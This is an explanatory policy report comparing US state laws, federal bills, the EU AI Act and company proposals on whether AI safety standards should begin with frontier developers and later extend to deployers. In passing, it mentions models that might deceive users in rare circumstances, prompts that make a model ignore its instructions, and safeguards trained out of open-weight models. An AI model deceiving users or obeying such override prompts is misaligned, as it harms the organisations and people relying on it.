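# Should government AI safety standards start with frontier developers and extend to everyone else later?

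## What would it mean to start with frontier developers and extend standards later?

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a government-backed requirement on how organisations test, secure, document or release an AI system, with some way to check compliance. Some governments and legislators want binding standards to apply first to frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A further proposal would extend the standards in stages to deployers and smaller developers. Smaller developers train or substantially modify less capable models. Deployers, such as hospitals and banks, use AI in their own work or offer it to others, usually without having trained the model.

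Frontier models are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, summarise a patient's record and answer questions about chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for regulators. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If a government acts early, it may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for firm data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

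Starting with a few companies is one response to that dilemma. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* justified focusing on frontier organisations by their higher risks, at a time when safety practice was still unsettled. Three US states have since enacted frontier laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat California's law partly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since it requires the companies with most of the expertise to disclose what they know about risk. They say that California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover as it puts the law into practice.

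### One model, four organisations

Suppose a frontier developer trains a large model and sells access to it. A software firm with forty staff fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of specialised examples, and builds a product that drafts hospital discharge letters. A hospital buys the product. A bank uses the original model to help sort loan applications.

The developer knows the most about a model because it chose the training data and method, can run the model with the safeguards switched off, and decides who gets access and when. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, focuses on initial developers for this reason, and adds that a precaution taken early in development can lower risk in many later applications at once. But the developer's knowledge is limited. NIST warns that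 a general-purpose model can end up in settings its developer never considered, and that test results may not hold in the real world.

The software firm knows its own additions best. It can check whether the letters are accurate and whether its fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals of dangerous requests. It can also create risks that the developer never tested for, because an AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. How much the firm controls depends on how it gets the model. If it works through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse and cut off access. If the model is open-weight, so that anyone can download its trained parameters, the firm can alter the safeguards as it likes and the developer cannot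 take the model back.

The hospital can check a sample of letters against its patients' records, decide which staff may use the tool, require a doctor to sign each letter, and switch the tool off. It has no practical way to find out whether the developer guards the model against theft, or whether the model would deceive its users in rare circumstances. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training builds such properties into a model, and that users will generally have little ability to detect them.

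The bank is in the same position regarding the model's hidden properties, but it alone decides how to use the output in granting or refusing a loan. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are wary of regulating uses, allow that an impact assessment could be prudent in that case.

So developers have most of the knowledge, while those who deploy or adapt their models have a fair share of the control. In line with this, NIST advises deployers and adapters to start with the information the developer shares, then look at the risks of their own setting. A hospital can do that only if the developer has tested the model and passed on useful information. Even someone who worries mainly about what happens in hospitals therefore has a reason to put disclosure duties on developers early. However, NIST's draft deals only with deliberate misuse, so it offers little help with a plain mistake in a discharge letter,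 which the hospital is better placed to catch than anyone upstream.

Other organisations are also involved. Cloud companies supply the computers and can help protect the model's parameters. Hosting platforms distribute open-weight models and can watch for signs of misuse.

### What safety standards require

Most of the standards under discussion began as company practice or as proposals from researchers. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential 2023 paper, suggested that the initial standards include risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny of the model's behaviour, release decisions based on the risk assessment, and monitoring after release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies by March 2025. Those policies set out how a company will evaluate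 its models for severe risks and how it will respond with security measures, safeguards and internal accountability.

The core of these standards is capability testing. Testers try to find out whether a model can, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into computer networks without human help. The developer can run these tests itself, or an independent evaluator can test the model or review the developer's own assessment. Legislators have gone back and forth on whether to require independent evaluation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all support outside scrutiny before release.

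Security standards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. A hospital that uses a model over the internet holds no weights, so a duty to guard them would require nothing of it.

A weaker publication duty requires a company only to publish, while a stronger one also sets standards for what it publishes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, found that nearly everyone now agrees on a published safety framework. In this document, a company sets out the severe harms it considers, how it assesses them and what it will do about them, often with commercially sensitive parts blacked out. A separate risk report gives the findings for one model. A company can satisfy the weaker duty with a poor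 framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the US government to hold each covered developer's framework to minimum federal standards, which would make the content enforceable as well as the act of publishing.

Incident reporting means telling a regulator when something has gone badly wrong. Three of the US state texts that CSIS compared set a usual deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets more deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health, rights or property.

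The strongest standard is a government power to block a release. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic would have limited that power to models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to the headline of TechSpot's report on the leaked draft (2026). Such limits matter because a government can block releases without them. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A company cannot comply with criteria it has not seen, so the government is controlling releases without setting much of a standard.

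*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies such a law would cover.

Voluntary promises differ from government standards, even when a government backs them, because a company can break them without breaking the law. In October 2026, the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation. A promise like this may shape a later standard.

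### Three designs that look alike in year one

People who say that rules should "start with the frontier" may mean any of three designs. In a staged rollout, a standard applies to one group first and to other groups later, under a stated plan. In a permanent tier, one group has stricter duties and the rest, typically small firms, are exempt from them, with no plan to change that. In the third design, one rule covers everybody, but some groups get a later start date.

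A hypothetical law helps to tell them apart. Suppose that before an organisation releases or uses an AI system, it must test the system for a list of dangerous capabilities and file the results with a regulator. The law would affect the frontier developer, the software firm and the hospital from the earlier example as follows.

| Design | Year one | Year three | Year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | The developer must test and file | The software firm joins, provided the regulator has found that the tests work | The hospital joins, provided a second review supports it |
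| Permanent tier | The developer must test and file | No change | No change |
| One rule, later start for some | The developer must test and file; the other two already have a fixed date in year three | All three must test and file | All three must test and file |

In the first year, the same single company files results under all three designs. No one could tell which law was in force just from who was complying, and a politician could describe any of the three as a first step.

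The two designs differ in what must happen before the standards extend beyond the frontier developer. Under the single rule, the legislature has already decided that the hospital will comply, and the delay only gives it time to prepare. Under the staged rollout, each new stage waits for a trigger, which may be a date, an event or, as here, a finding by the regulator. If every trigger is a date, the staged rollout is very close to the single rule. If the triggers are findings, the regulator can learn from the frontier developer's experience and fix the tests before the software firm has to run them. But if the regulator never publishes its finding, the software firm and the hospital stay outside the standards indefinitely, and the country has a permanent tier that nobody voted for. With a fixed date, the standards extend unless someone acts to stop them.

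A permanent tier can also come to cover new firms. If the software firm grows past the threshold, the measured level at which the duty begins, it must start to test and file. But the threshold itself doesn't change, so a firm that remains small stays exempt permanently.

Real proposals mix these designs. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis suggests that developers of frontier models should at first share them voluntarily with a new standards body, up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition of release in the United States. The rule would become stricter in stages, but its coverage would not expand, since Hassabis would exempt all non-frontier models, such as those from start-ups and universities. A clause dropped from California's bill came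 slightly closer to extending coverage. According to CSIS, it would have required the state's attorney general to alert the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but covering those developers would still have required a new statute.

### The same duties, or different ones

The table has the hospital doing in year six exactly what the developer did in year one. Hospital staff would therefore have to test whether a letter-drafting tool can help someone make a nerve agent. They would have neither the chemists nor the access to the underlying model, and NIST notes that even the organisations that develop these models may lack the expertise for some such tests. The hospital would probably file a copy of the developer's results, and the regulator would learn nothing new.

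Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill with a similar flaw. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to produce risk-management plans and impact assessments. Business users would also have had to answer technical questions that expert researchers might struggle with.

The alternative is to adapt the duty to what each group can see and control. The software firm might test only what its fine-tuning changed. The hospital might confirm that the developer's results exist, try the tool on its own records and report serious errors. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that favours open models, objected that NIST's first draft guidelines dwelt on initial developers and should set out the roles of the many others in the chain. NIST's second draft kept developers as the main audience but added separate advice for the others. The European Union's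 AI Act likewise requires all providers of general-purpose models to supply technical documentation and a copyright policy, but only providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and meet cybersecurity duties.

Adapted duties need not be lighter. Checking a few hundred letters against patients' records could cost the hospital much more than forwarding a developer's test report, and would probably catch more errors. Some duties need little change. A hospital can report a serious incident within 15 days about as easily as a developer can, and will often know of one first.

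But adaptation makes it harder to tell whether a standard has been extended. If frontier developers must pass outside tests before release, and six years later deployers must keep a list of the AI tools they use, both groups have duties, but the testing requirement still applies only to frontier developers. A plan to "extend standards to everyone" therefore means little unless it specifies which duties will apply to each group.

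A legislature considering this idea has two questions to settle. The first is whether standards should start with frontier developers, with the deployers in whose hands much of the harm would occur, or with everyone at once. The second is whether standards should later extend to the rest, and if so, when, on what trigger and with which duties. Answering one question does not settle the other. Hassabis would start with frontier developers and exempt everyone below the frontier, and a person could accept every argument for starting there without finding in them any reason to extend the standards.

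## Which AI laws and bills start with frontier developers, and do any say how they will extend?

California, New York and Illinois have placed binding safety duties on frontier developers, and the leading bills in Congress would do the same. None of the three state laws commits the state to covering smaller developers or deployers later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would let the regulator shrink the group of covered companies but not expand it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a plan for extension because it sets dates when duties begin for organisations that use AI in sensitive decisions. But those duties differ from the ones on frontier models, and the EU has already postponed the dates once.

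Most of the American laws and bills use training compute as their first test. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU's strictest model duties begin. Many add a financial test, so the heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues or AI budgets.

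| Text | Whom it covers | Main duties | Timing | How coverage can widen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; larger firms also publish a safety framework | Since January 2026 | Yearly advice on definitions, then a new statute |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same group | Similar, with faster incident reports | From January 2027 | Rulemaking, or a new statute |
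| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same group | Similar, plus independent audits | Enacted in 2026 | Revision of the thresholds |
| EU AI Act: models | Providers of general-purpose models from 10^23 FLOP, with more duties from 10^25 | Documentation and copyright policy; the top tier also evaluates and secures its models | Since August 2025 | The EU's AI Office can add a smaller model to the top tier |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Providers and deployers of any size | Risk management, human oversight, monitoring | December 2027 and August 2028 | Fixed dates in the law |
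| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Developers and deployers of systems that shape important decisions | Care against discrimination, impact assessments, notices | First February 2026, then June 2026 | Deployers in from the start |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $50 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; larger firms also publish frameworks and undergo audits | Frameworks within a year; main duties expire after three | Yearly advice on definitions |
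| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers | From transparency reports up to continuous outside assessment | Frameworks and audits within a year | The regulator can only raise thresholds |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Frontier labs | Government evaluators, safety standards, liability | Mostly 18 months after enactment | States may go further |

### California, New York and Illinois

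SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP must, whatever their revenue, publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

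Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Both laws share most of their definitions and duties with California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for later violations. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep their ownership filings with a state agency up to date. The Forum lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports in both states, but CSIS lists 15 days for Illinois, the same as for California.

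The most important difference is whether the states require independent audits. In July 2025, California's legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the bill passed. New York's did much the same. In both states, a developer now only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the duty. Within a year, state law moved from voluntary audits to compulsory ones, but for the same small group of companies.

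That group is very small. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI, and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers publish little about their training compute, and the three include nothing from Anthropic or Google, so the true number was probably higher, though the models would still come from only a handful of companies.

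Earlier drafts of these laws covered more. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters and on auditors. It would also have covered fine-tuned models that used at least 10^25 FLOP and $10 million of computing. An early version of RAISE covered distilled models, which developers make by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, if the computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS links that clause to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model appeared in January 2025. New York's legislators dropped the clause before the final text. A pending Michigan bill has a similar provision, which CSIS thinks legislators may drop too. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million to train if the developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year.

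These bills covered fewer organisations as they came closer to becoming law. Legislators could still cover the others later, but the final texts don't promise this, although such a promise would have been easy to include. California came closest, with a clause, later abandoned, on reporting to the legislature about risky smaller developers.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models. The law does require a state agency to advise the legislature each year on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". That advice could widen or narrow the law's coverage. CSIS points out that a government might raise a compute threshold because models at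 the old level have proved harmless, or lower it because better methods have made small models more powerful. New York gives its regulator the power to make rules, which can settle how a duty works in practice, but that power does not require anyone to apply the duty more widely.

Under all three laws, the forty-person software firm that fine-tunes a model for hospitals could operate for twenty years without being subject to frontier duties, unless it became a frontier developer.

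### The European Union's fixed dates

The EU passed its AI Act as a single law in 2024 but gave its parts different starting dates. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect first, in February 2025, and applied to everyone. Duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Duties on high-risk uses come last and affect many more organisations. These uses include credit and recruitment decisions, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

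According to CSIS, the EU's basic duties for AI models begin at 10^23 FLOP of compute, and the strictest at 10^25. The EU AI Office can also apply the strictest duties to a model below 10^25 if it judges that the model poses a systemic risk. This is the clearest power in any enacted law to extend frontier duties to a smaller developer without new legislation. CSIS considers California's abandoned clause slower but more democratic, because elected legislators would have had to approve each extension. The AI Office's power applies case by case and has no timetable, and the Office might never use it on a small firm.

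There is a timetable for high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that *The National Law Review* reported on in July 2026, delayed it. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first group of duties would have started.

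In this part of the law, an organisation's duties depend on what it does with AI and hardly at all on its size. If the bank that uses a general-purpose model to help sort loan applications operates in the EU, it will have to put a competent person in charge of overseeing the system, monitor how it performs, keep its logs and assess its effects on applicants' rights. These duties begin in December 2027 if the date holds. If the hospital's letter-drafting tool counts as a medical device, the high-risk duties could apply from August 2028. If the tool only turns a doctor's notes into readable prose, they may never apply.

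The high-risk part is one rule with a later start, one of the three designs described earlier. That makes the commitment much firmer than anything in the American laws, though legislators can still move the dates, as the Omnibus shows. The EU plans to extend regulation to deployers but has no plan to extend its frontier safety standards to them. Even if the high-risk rules start on schedule, the bank will never have to test whether a model can help to make a weapon, and the software firm will have to only if its model enters the top tier.

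The Act also has lighter requirements and penalties for small firms, but they must comply from the same day as everyone else. A small company can use a simplified form for its technical documentation and gets priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out a system under a regulator's supervision. The maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million could therefore pay at most €300,000, instead of €15 million under the ordinary rule. The lower cap applies for as long as the firm stays small.

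### Colorado began with the users

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, applies to AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs, housing and health care. It has no compute threshold. Under the original text, developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination and give their customers documentation. Deployers had more duties. They needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments, and had to tell people when AI was part of a decision and offer an appeal against a bad outcome.

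The bank would have been among the first organisations to comply. The frontier developer whose model it used might have had no duties, provided it had not marketed the model for lending. Colorado also indefinitely exempted deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees from several of the duties if they met certain conditions.

Colorado's AI Act was due to start in February 2026. In 2025 the legislature delayed it to the end of June 2026, and in 2026 the state began replacing it with a narrower law, planned for January 2027, that centres on notices to the people affected. Colorado's difficulty in even starting is a serious concern for any legislature that wants to begin with deployers. But the Act addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic harm, and it imposed heavy duties on a very large number of organisations at once, so its difficulties are weaker evidence against a light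 duty on deployers, such as reporting serious incidents.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It largely copied the state laws' definitions and duties, but would also require large frontier developers to hire a licensed outside auditor every six months. Most deployers were outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

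The draft set an end date for its main frontier duties but no date for extending them to other developers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the transparency and audit requirements would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Since developers had a year to publish their first safety framework, that duty might have operated for only two years. Starting in 2028, an official would have advised annually on whether to update the definitions, so the draft made at least some provision for learning.

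The draft would have shielded smaller developers from safety standards more than frontier developers or those who offer or use AI. It barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it left them free to regulate how people offer and use AI. A state could therefore still have regulated a hospital's use of AI. But a company training a model at 10^24 FLOP would have been below the federal threshold, and states could not have enforced laws aimed at model development against it.

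Obernolte introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among its cosponsors. It sorts developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, register with the regulator and pass an independent audit each year. A company counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Companies in this tier must hire a licensed verification organisation, which continuously assesses how they manage risk and has access to unredacted records.

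The large and very large tiers both exist from the start, and a company moves up by growing. A large developer must publish its framework within a year of the law's enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying, whichever is later. The tier system does not extend the law to new kinds of organisation over time.

The bill also lets the regulator, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, "by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but provides no equivalent power to reduce them. At least once every two years, the under secretary must review the thresholds and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted.

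Suppose that in 2029 a better training method lets a start-up match today's most dangerous models with only 10^25 FLOP. The under secretary could not bring the start-up under the law unless Congress passed a new one, but could raise the threshold to 10^27 FLOP without asking Congress, which would release some of the companies the law originally covered. This fits badly with the bill's instructions to choose thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, while taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances usually mean that less compute produces the same ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

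The bill's definition of a frontier model might unintentionally cover a few smaller firms. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model. It is unclear whether a firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model must also count the original compute. If so, our software firm with forty staff could fall into the lowest tier and have to produce a transparency report for each release. Otherwise, the firm could alter an open-weight frontier model's safeguards and have no obligations under the bill.

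The sponsors see leaving smaller firms out as one of the bill's purposes. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, praising it for recognising that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Rep. Jay Obernolte's office released a statement making a similar case, that smaller innovators should spend their time building technology rather than dealing with federal red tape. Neither statement presents the exemption as temporary.

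The July bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users, while the federal government would supervise the companies that build frontier models. This might work, but nobody would be in charge of coordinating the federal and state rules. For example, a state that wanted hospitals to check a developer's test results could not set rules for what those results contain.

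By December there were three newer proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal partner. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, released on 2 December according to Targeted News Service. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

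The MONITOR Act is a licensing law that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

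Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the duties would begin in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay applies to the frontier developers themselves and does not extend the law to others.

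Hashim and colleagues describe no later stage for smaller developers or deployers in any of the three proposals. Their short newsletter article could easily have left out a minor clause, so this omission is weaker evidence than the wording of the July bill. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act a floor on which states can build, and says it can adapt as the technology changes, in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States would thus be free to cover smaller developers, but the announcement doesn't commit them or Congress to doing so.

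### The White House's arrangements

The executive branch already has its own system for reviewing frontier developers' models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then considered a government review of the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. The order President Trump signed in June made the review voluntary. It invited developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, also has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before public release.

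The arrangement has since become stricter. The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, frontier developers already need something close to approval before a release, though Congress has passed no law requiring it.

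These standards for a few companies tightened in stages within months. Executive arrangements can change that quickly because no legislature has to vote. For the same reason, smaller developers and deployers can't know whether or when they will be covered. A later president could extend the arrangements to fifty companies or abandon them.

### What the companies propose

Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and that have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. The compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The spending test would catch a well-funded laboratory that has sold very little, which SB 53 would leave in its lighter tier. Anthropic would have the thresholds reviewed every year. This allows for revision in either direction, so it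 is more open to extension than the July FRONTIER Act, but it does not commit anyone to a later stage. (Anthropic's separate draft bill, which leaked in October, is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in the judgement of Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.)

OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, would have CAISI evaluate frontier models before release, and would also rely on private assessors and liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, says there are roughly five frontier labs. It suggests that with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry of assessors.

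The Institute adds that the requirement will be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. That would be much harder in a later stage. Five companies might release a few dozen models in a year, while the firms that fine-tune those models could release thousands of versions. A legislature that planned to extend the requirement would have to either commit the money to evaluate all of those versions in the same way or choose a cheaper duty for the smaller firms.

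## Why start with the most capable developers rather than with deployers or with everyone at once?

The case for beginning with frontier developers usually combines six claims:

1. The gravest new dangers appear first in the most capable models.
2. Only a few firms build those models.
3. A safeguard in a model protects everyone who later uses it.
4. A new regulator can examine five to ten firms properly, but not thousands.
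5. A mistake in an untested standard costs less while few organisations have to follow it.
6. Large firms can afford the fixed costs of compliance.

Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, made most of these claims in 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a similar starting point in 2025, but would regulate the companies themselves rather than particular models or uses. Someone could reject one or two of the claims and still want to start at the frontier. But some of the claims give no reason to extend the standards to everyone else later.

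### Where new dangers appear

A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they note that researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Developers can't test for everything a general-purpose model might do, and users often find abilities that the developer missed. For instance, users discovered that some models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step. If nobody can predict which abilities a new model will have, new dangers are most likely to appear in models more capable than any before them.

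In 2023 the paper treated this danger as a forecast, since no general-purpose model yet seemed able to threaten public safety on a large scale. By 2026 there was evidence for it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points to Anthropic's Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks, and he expects that biological risks may soon follow. He heads Anthropic and so has an interest in how people see the model, but the US government also treated the danger as real. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June the administration effectively restricted the release of Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6.

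The claim is weaker for specialised models. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, though it was a narrow system, nowhere near the frontier of general-purpose AI. Anderljung and colleagues leave such models out because, they argue, people who build them for harm do so knowingly, and existing law should already cover them or could easily be amended to. That reasoning seems sound for people who intend harm, but weaker for a laboratory that builds a risky tool for medical research and then fails to secure it.

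A small model can also come from a frontier company. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that month. They also point to dangers that don't come from a model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging a developer's security systems or a foreign government stealing a valuable training method. A law about large models or about uses could miss all of these, which is their main reason for regulating the developer as a whole.

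They count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. Including the largest Chinese developers would bring the total to only ten or twelve. The small number makes regulation easier, though it doesn't show that regulation is needed. The number also depends on the cost of training. Anderljung and colleagues accept that if millions of people could afford to build such models, governments might do better to regulate uses and strengthen society's defences.

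### What a safeguard in the model can do

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, so many more people can misuse such a model than could build it. Some of them are criminals, who will not file an impact assessment even if the law requires it. Hospitals and banks will obey rules about how they use AI, but they are rarely the users people fear will build biological weapons. For that kind of misuse, the developer may be the last law-abiding organisation with any control over what the model will do.

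Flaws spread the same way safeguards do. Suppose the hospital uses a model to write discharge letters and the bank uses the same model to sort loan applications. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the model ignore its instructions, both organisations become vulnerable at once, and neither can retrain the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare widely used AI systems to large banks because a failure at one developer could disrupt businesses across the economy, even if its model could not directly cause a catastrophe.

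But safeguards in a model often fail. Users find ways around them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train them away. Some harmful requests also look exactly like harmless ones. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, gives the example of fake product reviews in *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*. A real customer and a spammer may both ask a model to help write a kettle review, and the model can't tell them apart. The developer could block all such requests, but then honest customers would lose a useful tool.

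The claim is strongest for requests that almost nobody has a good reason to make, such as detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. It is weakest for ordinary tasks that can become harmful depending on who does them or why, which include most of what a bank or hospital does with AI.

### What a regulator can examine

Suppose a new agency employs 40 examiners who each work 200 days a year, for a total of 8,000 days. If it supervises eight frontier developers, it can spend 1,000 days on each, enough to keep a team of five there all year. If it supervises 4,000 organisations, it has two days for each. In two days an examiner could confirm that a safety framework exists and perhaps read it, but could not find out whether the organisation follows it.

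Ball and Ramakrishnan expect technical competence and legislators' attention to be scarce even with an unlimited budget, and they warn against spreading either too thinly. ARI says no independent private market for auditing exists, and concludes that the government must do the checking at first and hand it over gradually as good private firms emerge. The government's own capacity is also fragile. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that the Commerce Secretary created CAISI, which would license the auditors under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, and that no statute backs it.

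The example assumes that one agency supervises everyone with equal scrutiny. In practice, the bank already has a supervisor that inspects its lending, and the hospital has health regulators. These regulators know a lot about loans and patients, though they may know little about AI. A shortage of frontier AI experts is therefore a good reason not to have a new AI agency supervise 4,000 deployers, but it gives little reason to stop a banking supervisor from asking about the software that sorts loan applications.

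The agency's capacity can also grow. After two years with the frontier developers, its 40 examiners could train others, and some tests they first ran by hand might have become routine. The agency could then take on smaller developers without weakening its supervision of large ones. This makes capacity one of the better arguments for staging, provided the legislature pays for the extra staff.

Ball sees a danger in the same process. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional before his paper with Ramakrishnan, he warned that an agency set up to police frontier models could easily end up regulating how everybody uses AI. If few models turned out to be dangerous, its staff would have an incentive to find other things to regulate. Supporters of a staged rollout want some of this expansion, but they should share his concern about how it happens, because an agency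 that drifts into supervising hospitals has not had to show that supervising them does any good.

### Mistakes and costs

AI safety testing is young, so some early requirements will probably turn out to be useless. Suppose a law requires an annual report that costs $100,000 to prepare and that no regulator uses. This would waste $1 million a year if it applied to ten frontier developers, and $1 billion if it applied to 10,000 organisations. The broader requirement would also be harder to repeal, because thousands of firms would have hired compliance staff and other companies would be selling them compliance software.

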